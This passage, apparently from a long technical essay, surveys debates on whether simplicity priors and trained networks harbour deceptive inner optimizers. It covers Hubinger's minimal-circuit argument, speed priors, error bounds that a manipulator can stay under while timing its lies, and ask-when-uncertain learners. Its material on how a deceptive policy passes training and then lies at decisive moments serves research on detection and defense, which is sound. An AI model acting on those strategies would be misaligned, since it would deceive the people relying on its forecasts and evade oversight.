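Christiano's question about circuits uses a stricter limit. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so every step of a computation needs its own gate. Looking for the smallest circuit therefore penalizes both long descriptions and long computations.

Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could predict without including a hostile optimizer's deliberation. This is hard to prove because the optimizer may be cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure can find the part to remove. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it.

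The intuition also doesn't cover every kind of unwanted goal. One reader asked about the smallest circuit that spreads its genes as well as humans do. Working out every action from the goal of reproduction would take many gates, so the circuit would probably pursue food and friendship directly. It would keep pursuing them in a new environment where they no longer led to reproduction. Christiano agreed and said his argument plausibly applied only to optimizers that do the task as a means to something else.

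Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the hope fails for them too. His argument uses two assumptions and one construction.

1. There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit works by learning. Each task might be to classify an image on the basis of some labelled examples. The circuit searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that fits the examples, and then runs that policy.
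2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, which behaves well in order to be selected and later does something else.
3. Hubinger combines the tasks into one. The new task begins by drawing a starting situation from one of the old tasks, and it continues under that task's rules and rewards without ever crossing into another.

A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the old tasks. So the smallest circuit that reaches a given average on the old tasks is also the smallest that reaches that score on the combined task. By the second assumption, this circuit sometimes finds and runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively.

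This can happen because the fastest search for a policy may return one that isn't the fastest to run. We selected the outer circuit for its small size, but it selects policies by whatever method takes the least computation, which might mean looking for the simplest ones. In a sense, the outer circuit is aimed at the task, and the deception comes from the policy it finds. Preventing this would require what Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee", which means making the learned search prefer small circuits, as the search that produced it does.

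The construction is sound but contributes very little to the argument. A commenter observed that the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to deception, so it would work for any other property. It also doesn't use the fact that the circuit learns. It proves that having a deceptive smallest circuit for a set of tasks is equivalent to having one for a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and said that the story about learning was there to make the assumptions plausible.

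Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what people know. It could contain the right policy for each task and a rule for identifying the task. Hubinger answered that stored policies take up more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learner stays the same size. If each policy took a thousand gates and a learner took ten million, the learner would be smaller beyond ten thousand tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table of answers would be larger than a learner for a large enough set of tasks, but still expected the best circuit to use good heuristics instead of learning. Neither could check, because nobody knows the smallest circuit for any task of this kind.

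A later commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but noted that it doesn't show that the search for small circuits is at fault. If that search is safe, we could perhaps reward the circuit for using the same method in its own learning. Hubinger once thought a preference for small circuits might remove deception, but later stopped believing it.

### Different limits, different winners

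Some of the disagreement comes from treating several penalties as one. They have very different effects on a table of a billion unrelated yes-or-no answers and on a short program that takes $2^{200}$ steps.

| What the prior penalizes | Table of answers | Slow simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | About a billion bits | Only the program's length |
| Length and logarithm of running time | About a billion bits | Length plus 200 bits |
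| Number of gates | At least tens of millions of gates | Far too many gates to build |
| Longest chain of gates | About 30 gates, so very cheap | Very long, unless the work can run in parallel |

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argued that if we penalize only time or circuit depth, and do so strongly enough, we get a lookup table that has memorized everything. Such a table has no goals, but it is useless for cases it hasn't stored. To get a predictor that generalizes, we also need a substantial preference for simplicity, which is what favored the agents in the first place. Hubinger still thought that moving towards speed would probably make systems safer overall, though possibly less capable.

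*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) is more optimistic about the combination and expresses doubt about Hubinger's proof about circuits. Part of its argument, which also appears in Hubinger's circuit post, is that a deceptive system has to spend time checking whether training is over, while a system that just does the task doesn't. But the check might take a tiny fraction of the total computation. Under the speed prior, a check that made a program 1% slower would add a penalty of about a seventieth of a bit, which a slightly shorter description could easily outweigh.

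### Would an efficient system tolerate a saboteur?

Jessica Taylor's example of the alien rocket designers raises a puzzle about efficiency. An agent that can simulate the aliens already has all the computations that produced their design, so it is unclear why it would need to trust them.

*Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* answers this question with a small model. A rocket works only if a hash function, which scrambles a string in a way that is very hard to reverse, turns its design into a string starting with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial and error would take about $2^{100}$ attempts. The aliens know two working designs, a harmless one and a treacherous one that secretly serves them, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can check that the design works but can't find another. It would rather have a treacherous rocket than none, so it builds the rocket.

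The aliens succeed only because they know something the agent doesn't. If the agent could read both designs out of its own simulation, it would choose the harmless one and ignore the message. Taylor thought that an ideal agent should be able to do this, since it runs the aliens' thoughts itself. The exception would be a case where simulating minds with other values is the most efficient way to solve a problem, and the agent can't extract the solution from those minds directly. A commenter suspected that extracting the knowledge is usually possible but would slow the system down.

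Twelve days later, Taylor qualified this view in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*. The post models an agent as a tree of subagents, each with part of the overall goal. A goal can become corrupted at any level, so an efficient agent will contain some hostile processes and spend part of its resources controlling them.

Taylor expected that an agent could have this protection and still be maximally efficient. If hostile processes took over the system, they would need protection against hostile processes of their own. Unless every level is taken over in turn, some agent must have protection that works, and the original agent could have used it too. Taylor compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer that kills a whale can't go on to live as a whale does, because any body that finds food and survives in the sea has to control its own cancers. Cancer therefore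 puts whales at no special disadvantage against other animals that live in the same way.

The agent guards only what its goal refers to. Suppose the goal concerns an idealized computer, but the agent runs on a real one where rapidly accessing one part of the memory can flip bits in another. The agent would guard against every attack possible on the idealized computer but ignore attacks that flip bits this way, because its goal doesn't depend on what happens to the real hardware.

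The overhead of protection could also grow with the size of the system. Taylor compared this to a world that spends 10% more on security against its nations, which each spend 10% more on security against their cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If these increases multiply, a system with ten levels needs about 2.6 times the resources, and each further level adds another 10%. A commenter thought this overhead was unlikely to be an unrecoverable problem in practice, but agreed that it would rule out a proof that a protected system is as efficient as an unprotected one up to a constant factor.

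## Does a guarantee of small total error rule out manipulation?

To protect itself against hostile subprocesses, a system has to detect when they misbehave. A predictor already has a simple way to do this, because it gives less weight to hypotheses whose forecasts are wrong. Theorists have proved that this keeps the predictor's total error below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Some people think this limit rules out manipulation.

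### Deriving the bound

The usual measure of error is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, about 0.014 bits if it was 99%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their log losses add, and the total loss on a string $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string.

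Let $h$ be the hypothesis that correctly describes the source of the data, and let its starting weight be $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its description length. The mixture $M$ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is $2^{-K}h(x)$. So

$$M(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K}\,h(x)$$

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + K$$

The mixture's excess loss, meaning its loss minus that of $h$, is at most $K$ bits on every string of any length.

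The three programs that fit 0101 are a small example. Program C held 1/19 of the weight, so if C is right, the excess loss is at most $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2 bits. The predictor loses 2.7 bits when a 1 appears and rules out A, then another 1.6 when the next bit rules out B, and makes no more errors after that.

We can restart this derivation at any moment, using the current weights as the starting weights. If the correct hypothesis now has a share $w$ of the total weight, future excess loss sums to at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits.

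### A version that a computer could run

The derivation doesn't require the uncomputable universal prior. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) applies it to programs of exactly $N$ bits that must finish within fixed limits on memory and time. Each program reads an input, such as a picture, and gives a probability for its label. All the programs start with equal weight, but behavior that takes fewer bits to specify still gets more weight in total. If a program needs only $K$ bits, the other $N-K$ can be anything, so about $2^{N-K}$ of the $2^N$ strings behave identically and together hold about $2^{-K}$ of the weight.

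For any program $q$ that fits within the limits, the mixture's total expected loss is at most $q$'s total expected loss plus $q$'s description length. Changing the universal machine adds a constant to this bound, as it does for the universal prior, and requires somewhat more memory and time. Bushnaq also derives a bound of the same form for neural networks.

Bushnaq's bound assumes nothing about how the inputs arise. Many guarantees in machine learning require the test cases to come from the same source as the training cases, so they don't cover a classifier trained on animals outdoors and then used on animals indoors. Bushnaq's bound also covers that case. This matters for manipulation because a decisive moment is likely to differ from the moments before it.

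However, the bound compares the mixture with the best program that fits within the time limit, and that program may predict much worse than the truth. A realistic time limit rules out simulating physics exactly, so an honest program can only approximate it. A manipulator with a slightly better model would steadily gain weight over the honest program, and could later use that advantage to make false predictions without pushing the mixture's total loss past the bound.

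Some problems have no efficient predictor. Bushnaq notes that people still predict many real things quite well with practical amounts of computation, but does not know why.

### How many lies fit under the limit?

Suppose a manipulator holds 8/9 of the weight and an honest hypothesis holds 1/9. They have always agreed, but now somebody asks whether a dam will fail tonight. The honest hypothesis gives failure a probability of 0.99 and the manipulator gives it 0.01. The mixture's forecast is

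$$\tfrac{1}{9}(0.99) + \tfrac{8}{9}(0.01) \approx 0.12$$

The town decides not to evacuate, and the dam fails. The mixture's excess loss is about 3.1 bits, which is within the guaranteed bound of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. The honest hypothesis now holds 93% of the weight, so the predictor will be trustworthy from now on, but that is too late to help the town.

A manipulator with more weight can lie more than once. In the earlier example with invented lengths, the agents' program was 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so its weight was about a million times as large. The table shows what happens if the agents repeat the same lie, each time assigning a probability of 1% to an event that has a probability of 99% under the honest hypothesis and that then occurs.

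| Lie | Manipulator's weight relative to the honest hypothesis | Mixture's forecast | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,050,000 to 1 | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| Second | 10,600 to 1 | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| Third | 107 to 1 | 1.9% | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 1.1 to 1 | 48% | 1.0 |

The manipulator controls the forecast almost completely three times, and the total error stays just under 20 bits. That would be an excellent guarantee for weather forecasts, since three bad ones in a lifetime do little harm. But log loss doesn't measure what depends on a forecast, so a wrong answer about the dam adds exactly as much to the total as an equally wrong answer about drizzle.

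The bound becomes reassuring once the honest hypothesis has most of the weight. If its share is 99%, the bound limits all future excess loss to 0.015 bits, which isn't enough for even one such lie. But the argument about the universal prior is over whether honest hypotheses have most of the weight.

### The dispute over timing

In the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reader defended induction over programs with limited length and running time. A critic asked how anyone could know that the winning programs would generalize well and have no goals of their own. The reader answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

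The critic believed that such bounds were asymptotic or average-case, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining how they rule out inner optimizers. The reader correctly replied that this bound covers the total expected error over every prediction the system will ever make. This means a predictor can't keep making seriously wrong predictions forever. But the critic already knew of a very similar bound and was not reassured, because inner optimizers also predict very well on average. They therefore "exist well below the bound" and can choose carefully when to be wrong.

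The critic also pointed to false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose, which need not add to the total error. In Matolcsi's story, the Oracle predicts that the President will regret going to war. If the humans believe this and give in, the prediction is never tested, so the manipulator loses no weight and can tell the same lie again.

The reader was also optimistic because manipulators might not hold much weight. A program that runs a general learner, which then finds and runs a second program, should almost never be the shortest way to write that second program. The critic had the opposite intuition about moderately complex worlds, where describing the world may take more bits than describing many kinds of learner. The reader conceded that the theorem covers only programs that do nothing except output predictions. A program on a real computer might try to attack the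 hardware.

### Asking when hypotheses disagree

The forecast of 12% for the dam hides a disagreement between 99% and 1%. A predictor could respond to such a disagreement by asking for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that does this while imitating a person, whom they call the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each available action, given everything that has happened so far. At every step the learner does the following:

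1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action, and it updates the weights on the answer.

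Suppose the choice is whether to evacuate the town, and the two hypotheses disagree, as before, about what the demonstrator would do. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the learner keeps the honest hypothesis, whose share is 0.11. The lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to each action is 0.01, so the learner asks the demonstrator 98% of the time. When the kept hypotheses agree exactly, it doesn't ask at all.

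As long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action without asking. A manipulator can then make the learner ask the demonstrator more often, but can't make it more likely to do something the demonstrator would avoid.

The main assumption is that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly and has a positive starting weight $w$. This is called realizability. The threshold $\alpha$ must also be smaller than $w$, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. The environment can be anything, and it never has to restart after a mistake, which earlier formal work on imitation required. Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that:

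- The learner keeps the true hypothesis at every step, forever, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w$ is one in a thousand and $\alpha$ is one in a million, this is 99.9%.
- The probability of asking shrinks towards zero. If $\theta_t$ is that probability at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

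- If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it remains unlikely with the learner acting, apart from the small chance that the learner drops the true hypothesis. This also requires that the consequences of an action don't depend on who chose it, and that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't either.

Unlike the ordinary error bound, the last result limits the probability of particular disasters, however bad they are. But the limit is weak, because it tightens only as a power of the logarithm of the event's improbability and loosens the longer the learner runs.

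The limit on questions is also very loose. With two actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{22}$. The authors are unsure whether a better proof could remove the cubic dependence on $\alpha$.

Performance can be far better than the theorem guarantees. In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner starts with about half a million hypotheses and handles about 12,000 requests. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for one request in 25, and no client quit. The theorem's limit here is around $10^{50}$ if all the hypotheses start with equal weight. The toy hypotheses are just tables of fixed probabilities, so the example shows that the method can learn efficiently but doesn't test it against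 anything that tries to deceive.

Cohen and colleagues list realizability and the choice of $\alpha$ as the main weaknesses. They offer no general way to estimate $w$, and any model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Even a small difference could be serious, because if an honest approximation keeps predicting slightly worse than a manipulator, its weight will eventually drop below any fixed threshold.

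The method also needs someone who can supply the correct answer. An imitator can always ask the demonstrator, whose choice is correct by definition. But nobody can say in advance what a person will conclude after a year in a sealed room. A predictor could decline to answer when its hypotheses give different predictions, but its users would then get no forecast on the questions that manipulators care about most.

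### How many questions would it ask?

Cohen announced the paper in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Christiano replied with a case in which the learner has to ask about every decision. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a person, only one of which is correct, and $N$ decisions to make. On nearly every decision, one wrong hypothesis predicts a different action and all the others predict the right one. But on one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct one does not. Because the one hypothesis that disagrees might be correct, the learner must ask every time. With a million hypotheses, it must ask about a million questions, even though the bound on its excess log loss is only 20 bits.

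Cohen agreed with the reasoning but called the situation "pretty preposterous". Most wrong hypotheses are bad at predicting. If each observation eliminates half of the remaining weight, a surviving hypothesis soon holds a large share of it, even if it started with very little. The difficulty begins only when the remaining rivals are competent manipulators that lie at different times. The number of questions then depends on their weight relative to that of the true hypothesis.

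Vanessa Kosoy made this precise for a simpler case in which people behave deterministically and choose between two actions. Suppose the malign hypotheses together have a starting weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true one has at least $\delta$. The predictor discards every hypothesis that starts below $\delta$. It answers without asking only if all the surviving hypotheses agree, or if one answer leads the other by more than $\varepsilon$, so that the malign hypotheses can't have decided the result. It then needs roughly

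$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

questions. At first, each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each question may remove only one hypothesis, with a weight of perhaps no more than $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in a billion, the total is about a thousand questions.

Christiano accepted this result but thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more. If a model is a trillion bits long, 100 bits are only a ten-billionth of its length, so it would be surprising if the shortest honest and malign models differed in length by less than that. As in their other exchanges, Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter.

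Cohen also pointed out that one question is enough to expose a single manipulator, however much weight it has. Christiano replied that a manipulator 100 bits shorter than the honest model would have about $2^{100}$ variants that are also shorter than the honest model, since there are that many ways to fill the spare bits. If those bits made the variants lie at different times, exposing each one could require a separate question.

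They also disagreed about whether manipulators would spread out their lies. Doing so would use up the demonstrator's time and help the other manipulators, but Cohen saw no reason for any one of them to volunteer for a lie that the learner would catch. Christiano answered that if there are a billion manipulators and the demonstrator can answer only a billion questions, some manipulator should be able to do at least as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen replied that the learner asks whenever the hypotheses it has kept disagree, regardless of how important the question is, so a lie triggers a question as long as the honest hypothesis is among them. This stops the lie only if somebody is always available to answer. Christiano also worried that many such systems might stop to ask at the same moment.

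### The cost of keeping every contender

Even if the learner rarely asks questions, deciding whether to ask one takes a lot of computation. Suppose the honest hypothesis has a millionth of the leading hypothesis's weight. The learner has to set $\alpha$ below one in a million, and it may then have to keep about a million hypotheses. It must run all of them at every step, because detecting a disagreement requires computing every forecast. If running one hypothesis costs a cent, each step could cost $10,000. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so this check would multiply their computation by something like $\varepsilon/\delta$.

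Kosoy hoped for a method that needs less computation. A manipulator has to know both the honest forecast and the false one it plans to give, and it does this without running a million hypotheses. An equally efficient algorithm should therefore be able to detect that two answers are plausible and avoid choosing between them. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm, and Kosoy had several ideas but no solution.

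One idea was to train a set of neural networks from different random starting points and ask a person when the networks disagree. Hubinger objected that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, perhaps more so as they get larger. If they all had the same flaw, they would agree on a wrong answer.

Kosoy also suggested training one network to recognize its own uncertainty by having it practise on many artificial worlds, where its mistakes do no harm. It would get a small reward for an accurate forecast, nothing for asking instead, and a penalty for giving any outcome much more than its true probability. Hubinger thought that any network capable enough to be useful would be able to tell the real world from the practice worlds, and could wait until it was in the real one to deceive. Kosoy replied that if the practice worlds come from a prior that also covers the real one, the network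 cannot tell them apart. This reply again relies on the realizability assumption, which Hubinger doubted would hold in practice.

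## Do trained networks share the universal prior's biases?

Training a neural network involves an implicit prior, because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and some are much more likely to result than others. Christiano thinks this prior is a safety problem too.

He starts from the claim that the prior is arbitrary. Training may favour the network with the smallest weights, or the one gradient descent reaches most easily, and neither preference has much to do with what a thoughtful person would believe. A reasoner who knew nothing about our world could still improve on such a prior, for example by considering only worlds in which somebody exists to make observations. The easiest way for a network to predict well may therefore be to contain a reasoner with a better prior, much as the shortest python^10 programs contain ordinary Python. Many goals would give this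 reasoner a motive to predict well as long as somebody was checking its predictions.

Christiano also had a milder worry that, even without hidden aims, the reasoner might learn to answer only the kinds of question that people can check. That would help AI systems whose goals require only such answers. He was unsure how serious either problem is in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that they would matter. His preferred remedy was to give the outer system such a good prior that no reasoner inside it could do better.

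The claim holds for real networks only if a reasoner is simple to encode in them, they have enough computation to run it, and gradient descent can find it. There is evidence that networks can learn a prior of their own. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to pick the simplest hypothesis that accounts for the examples in their input, if their training tasks vary in complexity. Such a transformer contains a learner with a useful prior, but nothing in the result suggests that this learner has goals.

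### What random networks compute

We can observe a network's prior by setting its weights at random, without training, and recording which function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs, has two layers of 40 artificial neurons, and gives one yes-or-no answer. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) such lists. The network can produce almost all of them.

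Some lists came up again and again among the ten billion random networks. If every list were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The curve that fits the results gives the most common list a probability of about 1%. Extending the curve to the rarest lists gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can directly show fewer than ten of those orders.

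The common lists were simple ones. If $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the complexity of a function $f$, the results fit the bound

$$P(f) \;\le\; 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. This looks a lot like the universal prior's $2^{-K}$.

A bias in random networks matters only if it survives training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this with a ten-layer network whose bias they could weaken by drawing its initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test.

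When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakened one. The weakened network was still biased towards the simplest functions, which were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the weakened bias was too small to offset this. In the strongly biased network the two effects nearly cancelled, so a random setting of the weights was about equally likely to give any level of complexity. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

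Mingard and colleagues also predicted the results of training without training any networks. They multiplied the prior from random weights by a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the target, and the prediction closely matched the results of a thousand training runs. The full calculation is impossible for standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, but there too, weakening the bias made trained networks less accurate.

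### How close is this to the shortest program?

The small experiments measure complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding chunks that repeat. It would barely shorten the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them. A simulated universe is an extreme case, since Lempel-Ziv would compress its output no further than the camera data it imitates. The experiments therefore show a preference for patterns that are easy to detect, which is weak evidence about hypotheses that are short only because running time doesn't count.

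The functions are also too small to test the argument. Xu roughly estimated that a program containing agents would take 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Writing out all 128 answers takes the same number of bits, so a program containing agents would be no shorter than a list of the answers.

Networks are also biased towards some simple functions over others. The bound above is an upper limit, so it allows a simple function to be very rare. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. Such functions are simple, but many other simple functions lack this property. For instance, a rule for whether an odd number of switches are on takes one line to write, but flipping any switch changes the answer.

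*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several other ways researchers have defined a "simple" function, such as having few straight pieces in its decision boundary, varying slowly, or being learnable by a small network. Paren expects these definitions to agree in most practical cases but finds no consensus on which is right.

Sterkenburg raises the more basic objection that any predictor can be described as preferring simplicity, because we can always invent a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor assigns high probability. Similarly, for any prediction method a computer can run, we can choose a universal machine and some limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Calling a network such an approximation therefore tells us very little about it. The approximation also loses the guarantee of eventually predicting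 every computable sequence, which was the main attraction of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the results of Mingard and colleagues interesting, but sees no use in treating the networks' prior as a stand-in for the universal one. He would rather ask what bias the networks have and which data it suits. Mingard and colleagues themselves say it will take much more work to find out whether the connection is superficial.

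If Sterkenburg is right, any argument that networks are malign has to be based on the bias they actually have. It can't rest on the claims that the universal prior is malign and that networks approximate it.

### Volume in place of length

Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* measures description length in a network without using a compressor. The learner in it is Bayesian, and averages over all settings of the weights within some range as Solomonoff induction averages over programs. For a particular setting $w^*$, define

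$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) = \log_2 \frac{\text{volume of all allowed settings}}{\text{volume of settings that match } w^* \text{ to within } \varepsilon}$$

where two settings match if their log-probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input.

Suppose a network has ten weights, each between −1 and 1. Three of them must be within 0.01 of particular values, and the other seven have no effect on the output. The acceptable values for each of the three cover a hundredth of its range, so $C$ is $3\log_2 100$, or about 20 bits. The seven unused weights add nothing to $C$, just as the unused bits at the end of a program added nothing in Bushnaq's result for bounded programs.

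After $n$ observations, the learner's expected total loss satisfies

$$L_{\text{learner}} \;\le\; L_{w^*} + n\varepsilon + C(w^*,\varepsilon)$$

The proof is nearly the same as for programs, because the settings that match $w^*$ together have a share $2^{-C}$ of the starting weight. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the second term but increases the third, because fewer settings match $w^*$ closely. With more data, the best $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

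Two parameter settings count toward the same volume only if they give the same output on every possible input. An honest network and one that lies in a single rare situation therefore have separate volumes, even if they agree on all the training data, and the one with the larger volume controls the forecast. Volume plays the role here that program length plays in the universal prior, but nobody has estimated the volumes for anything like an honest model and a malign one.

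We could reuse the estimates for programs if the two kinds of learner were interchangeable, and Bushnaq offers a conjecture for each direction:

- **Programs can replace networks.** A learner that averages over bounded programs predicts about as well as any network, with an extra loss equal to the number of bits needed to describe the network and its architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network.
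- **Networks can replace programs.** A learner that averages over a network's weights predicts about as well as any bounded program, with an extra loss equal to the program's length plus the bits needed to build a bounded universal machine inside the network.

If both claims were true, switching from programs to networks would be little more than a change of programming language. But Bushnaq expects the claim that networks can replace programs to fail for many architectures, since some can't imitate a general computer at all. The definition of a network here is broad enough to include families of polynomials.

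Recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves, and transformers that write out their reasoning can both imitate a bounded computer. Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for such transformers but failed, because a short program leaves many neurons unused, and their weights add to $C$ unless they are completely free. A neuron with a very negative bias never switches on, so its other weights can take almost any value, but the bias itself can't. Each unused neuron therefore adds something to $C$, and his attempt gives a bound equal to the program's length times a factor greater than one. Even a factor of 1.1 would add 45 bits to the bound for a 450-bit program, while the agents won the earlier example by only 20 bits.

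Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a different link to program length. The theorem covers transformers that apply the same layers over and over, for as many loops as they need, and store each weight with fixed precision. It says how small the weights can be, in total, if the network is to compute a given function. When the shortest program for the function has $K$ bits, this minimum approaches

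$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

as $K$ grows, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight. A million-bit program would need about 50,000 such weights. Each one carries about 20 bits, mostly through its position, because there are a great many places in the network where it could be.

Engineers routinely use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Musat shows that with the right penalty, the best setting of the weights compresses the data almost as well as the best single hypothesis under the universal prior. The number of loops doesn't affect the penalty, so a slow program is as good as a fast one. This result brings a standard training objective closer to the conditions of Christiano's original argument than any other has.

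However, "almost as well" means the ratio of the two description lengths approaches one, so the approximation could easily hide a 20-bit gap between an honest program and a malign one. The theorem also describes the best possible setting, which training may never reach. Musat looked for a similar result about random weights and found an obstacle. As the network grows, independently drawn weights give either almost no networks with small total weight or almost only networks that never output anything.

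### Can gradient descent find what the prior favours?

Bayesian learning compares every setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent only moves from one setting to another nearby. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent ends up at each of the zero-error settings about equally often. According to a related paper, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the prior from random weights should be informative about trained networks as long as gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference well enough. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found supports this for small problems.

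Some researchers object that local search is a different learning method, and that a solution's volume doesn't matter if no path leads to it. Their standard example is parity. In one version, a lamp is connected to 40 switches, but only 20 affect it, and it lights when an odd number of those 20 are on. There are about $10^{11}$ ways to choose 20 switches out of 40. The rule fits in a short program, and Gaussian elimination can find the 20 switches from slightly more than 40 observations. But someone who has identified only 19 of them still predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip, so gradient descent gets almost no sign that it is close. Theorists have proved that any method that learns only from statistical averages over the data needs exponentially many of those averages to solve the hardest parity problems.

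Paren trained small transformers and plain multilayer networks on parities of different sizes, with and without label errors. The transformers handled errors better than the plain networks but had more trouble with long parities. The plain networks kept improving with more data, whereas more data could hurt the transformers. One transformer that was twice as wide, with 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps, did worse than the smaller version because learning from so many different examples was slower. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the plain networks and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, these results are hard to explain by a single preference for short programs that all networks share.

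A simulated universe would probably be even harder for gradient descent to find than a parity function. If one of the universe's laws were wrong, a civilization might never appear, and the output would then be useless for prediction. A half-finished simulation wouldn't improve the forecasts, so training wouldn't push the network toward completing it. This doesn't rule out a planner that develops in stages, each of which improves the forecasts a little.

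### How much can one forward pass compute?

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 27 billion weights, so it does about 54 billion operations per token.

Most of a network's operations happen in parallel, so its step-by-step reasoning is limited by the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate that this chain has at most 11,662 steps in Gemma 3 27B, even with the longest text the model can take in. Each step is a simple operation on one or two numbers. Adding up a thousand numbers, for example, takes ten steps, because many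 pairs can be added at the same time.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to simulate a civilization, but even an absurdly low estimate is too high for a forward pass. Suppose a million people live for a thousand years, and simulating each person takes one operation per simulated second. The total is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, as many as nearly 600,000 forward passes perform. If each second depends on the one before, the simulation also needs about 30 billion sequential steps. At one step per simulated second, a single pass could cover only a little over three hours of history. A real simulation would need vastly more computation for each person, and would first have to simulate the evolution of life.

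So the civilizations in Christiano's original argument can't run inside a forward pass, but his claim about networks requires much less. Training could build a planner into the weights, along with conclusions that the planner would otherwise have to work out each time. The planner could also reason about distant simulators in general terms, as in Kosoy's version of the argument, without simulating anyone.

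How much such a planner could work out in one go is partly an empirical question. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of problems without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. It estimated how long a person would need for problems that each model gets right half the time, which was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Measured instead by how much a separate reasoning model had to write to solve the same problems, GPT-5.5 managed the equivalent of about 1,500 tokens.

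The three-minute figure has doubled about once a year since 2019, although the data are compatible with doubling times from five and a half months to nearly two years. If the trend continues, the figure will reach about 25 minutes by 2030. Some of the problems test recall as well as reasoning, and for some problem sets another AI model estimated how long humans would take. But better prompting might reveal more ability than the tests showed.

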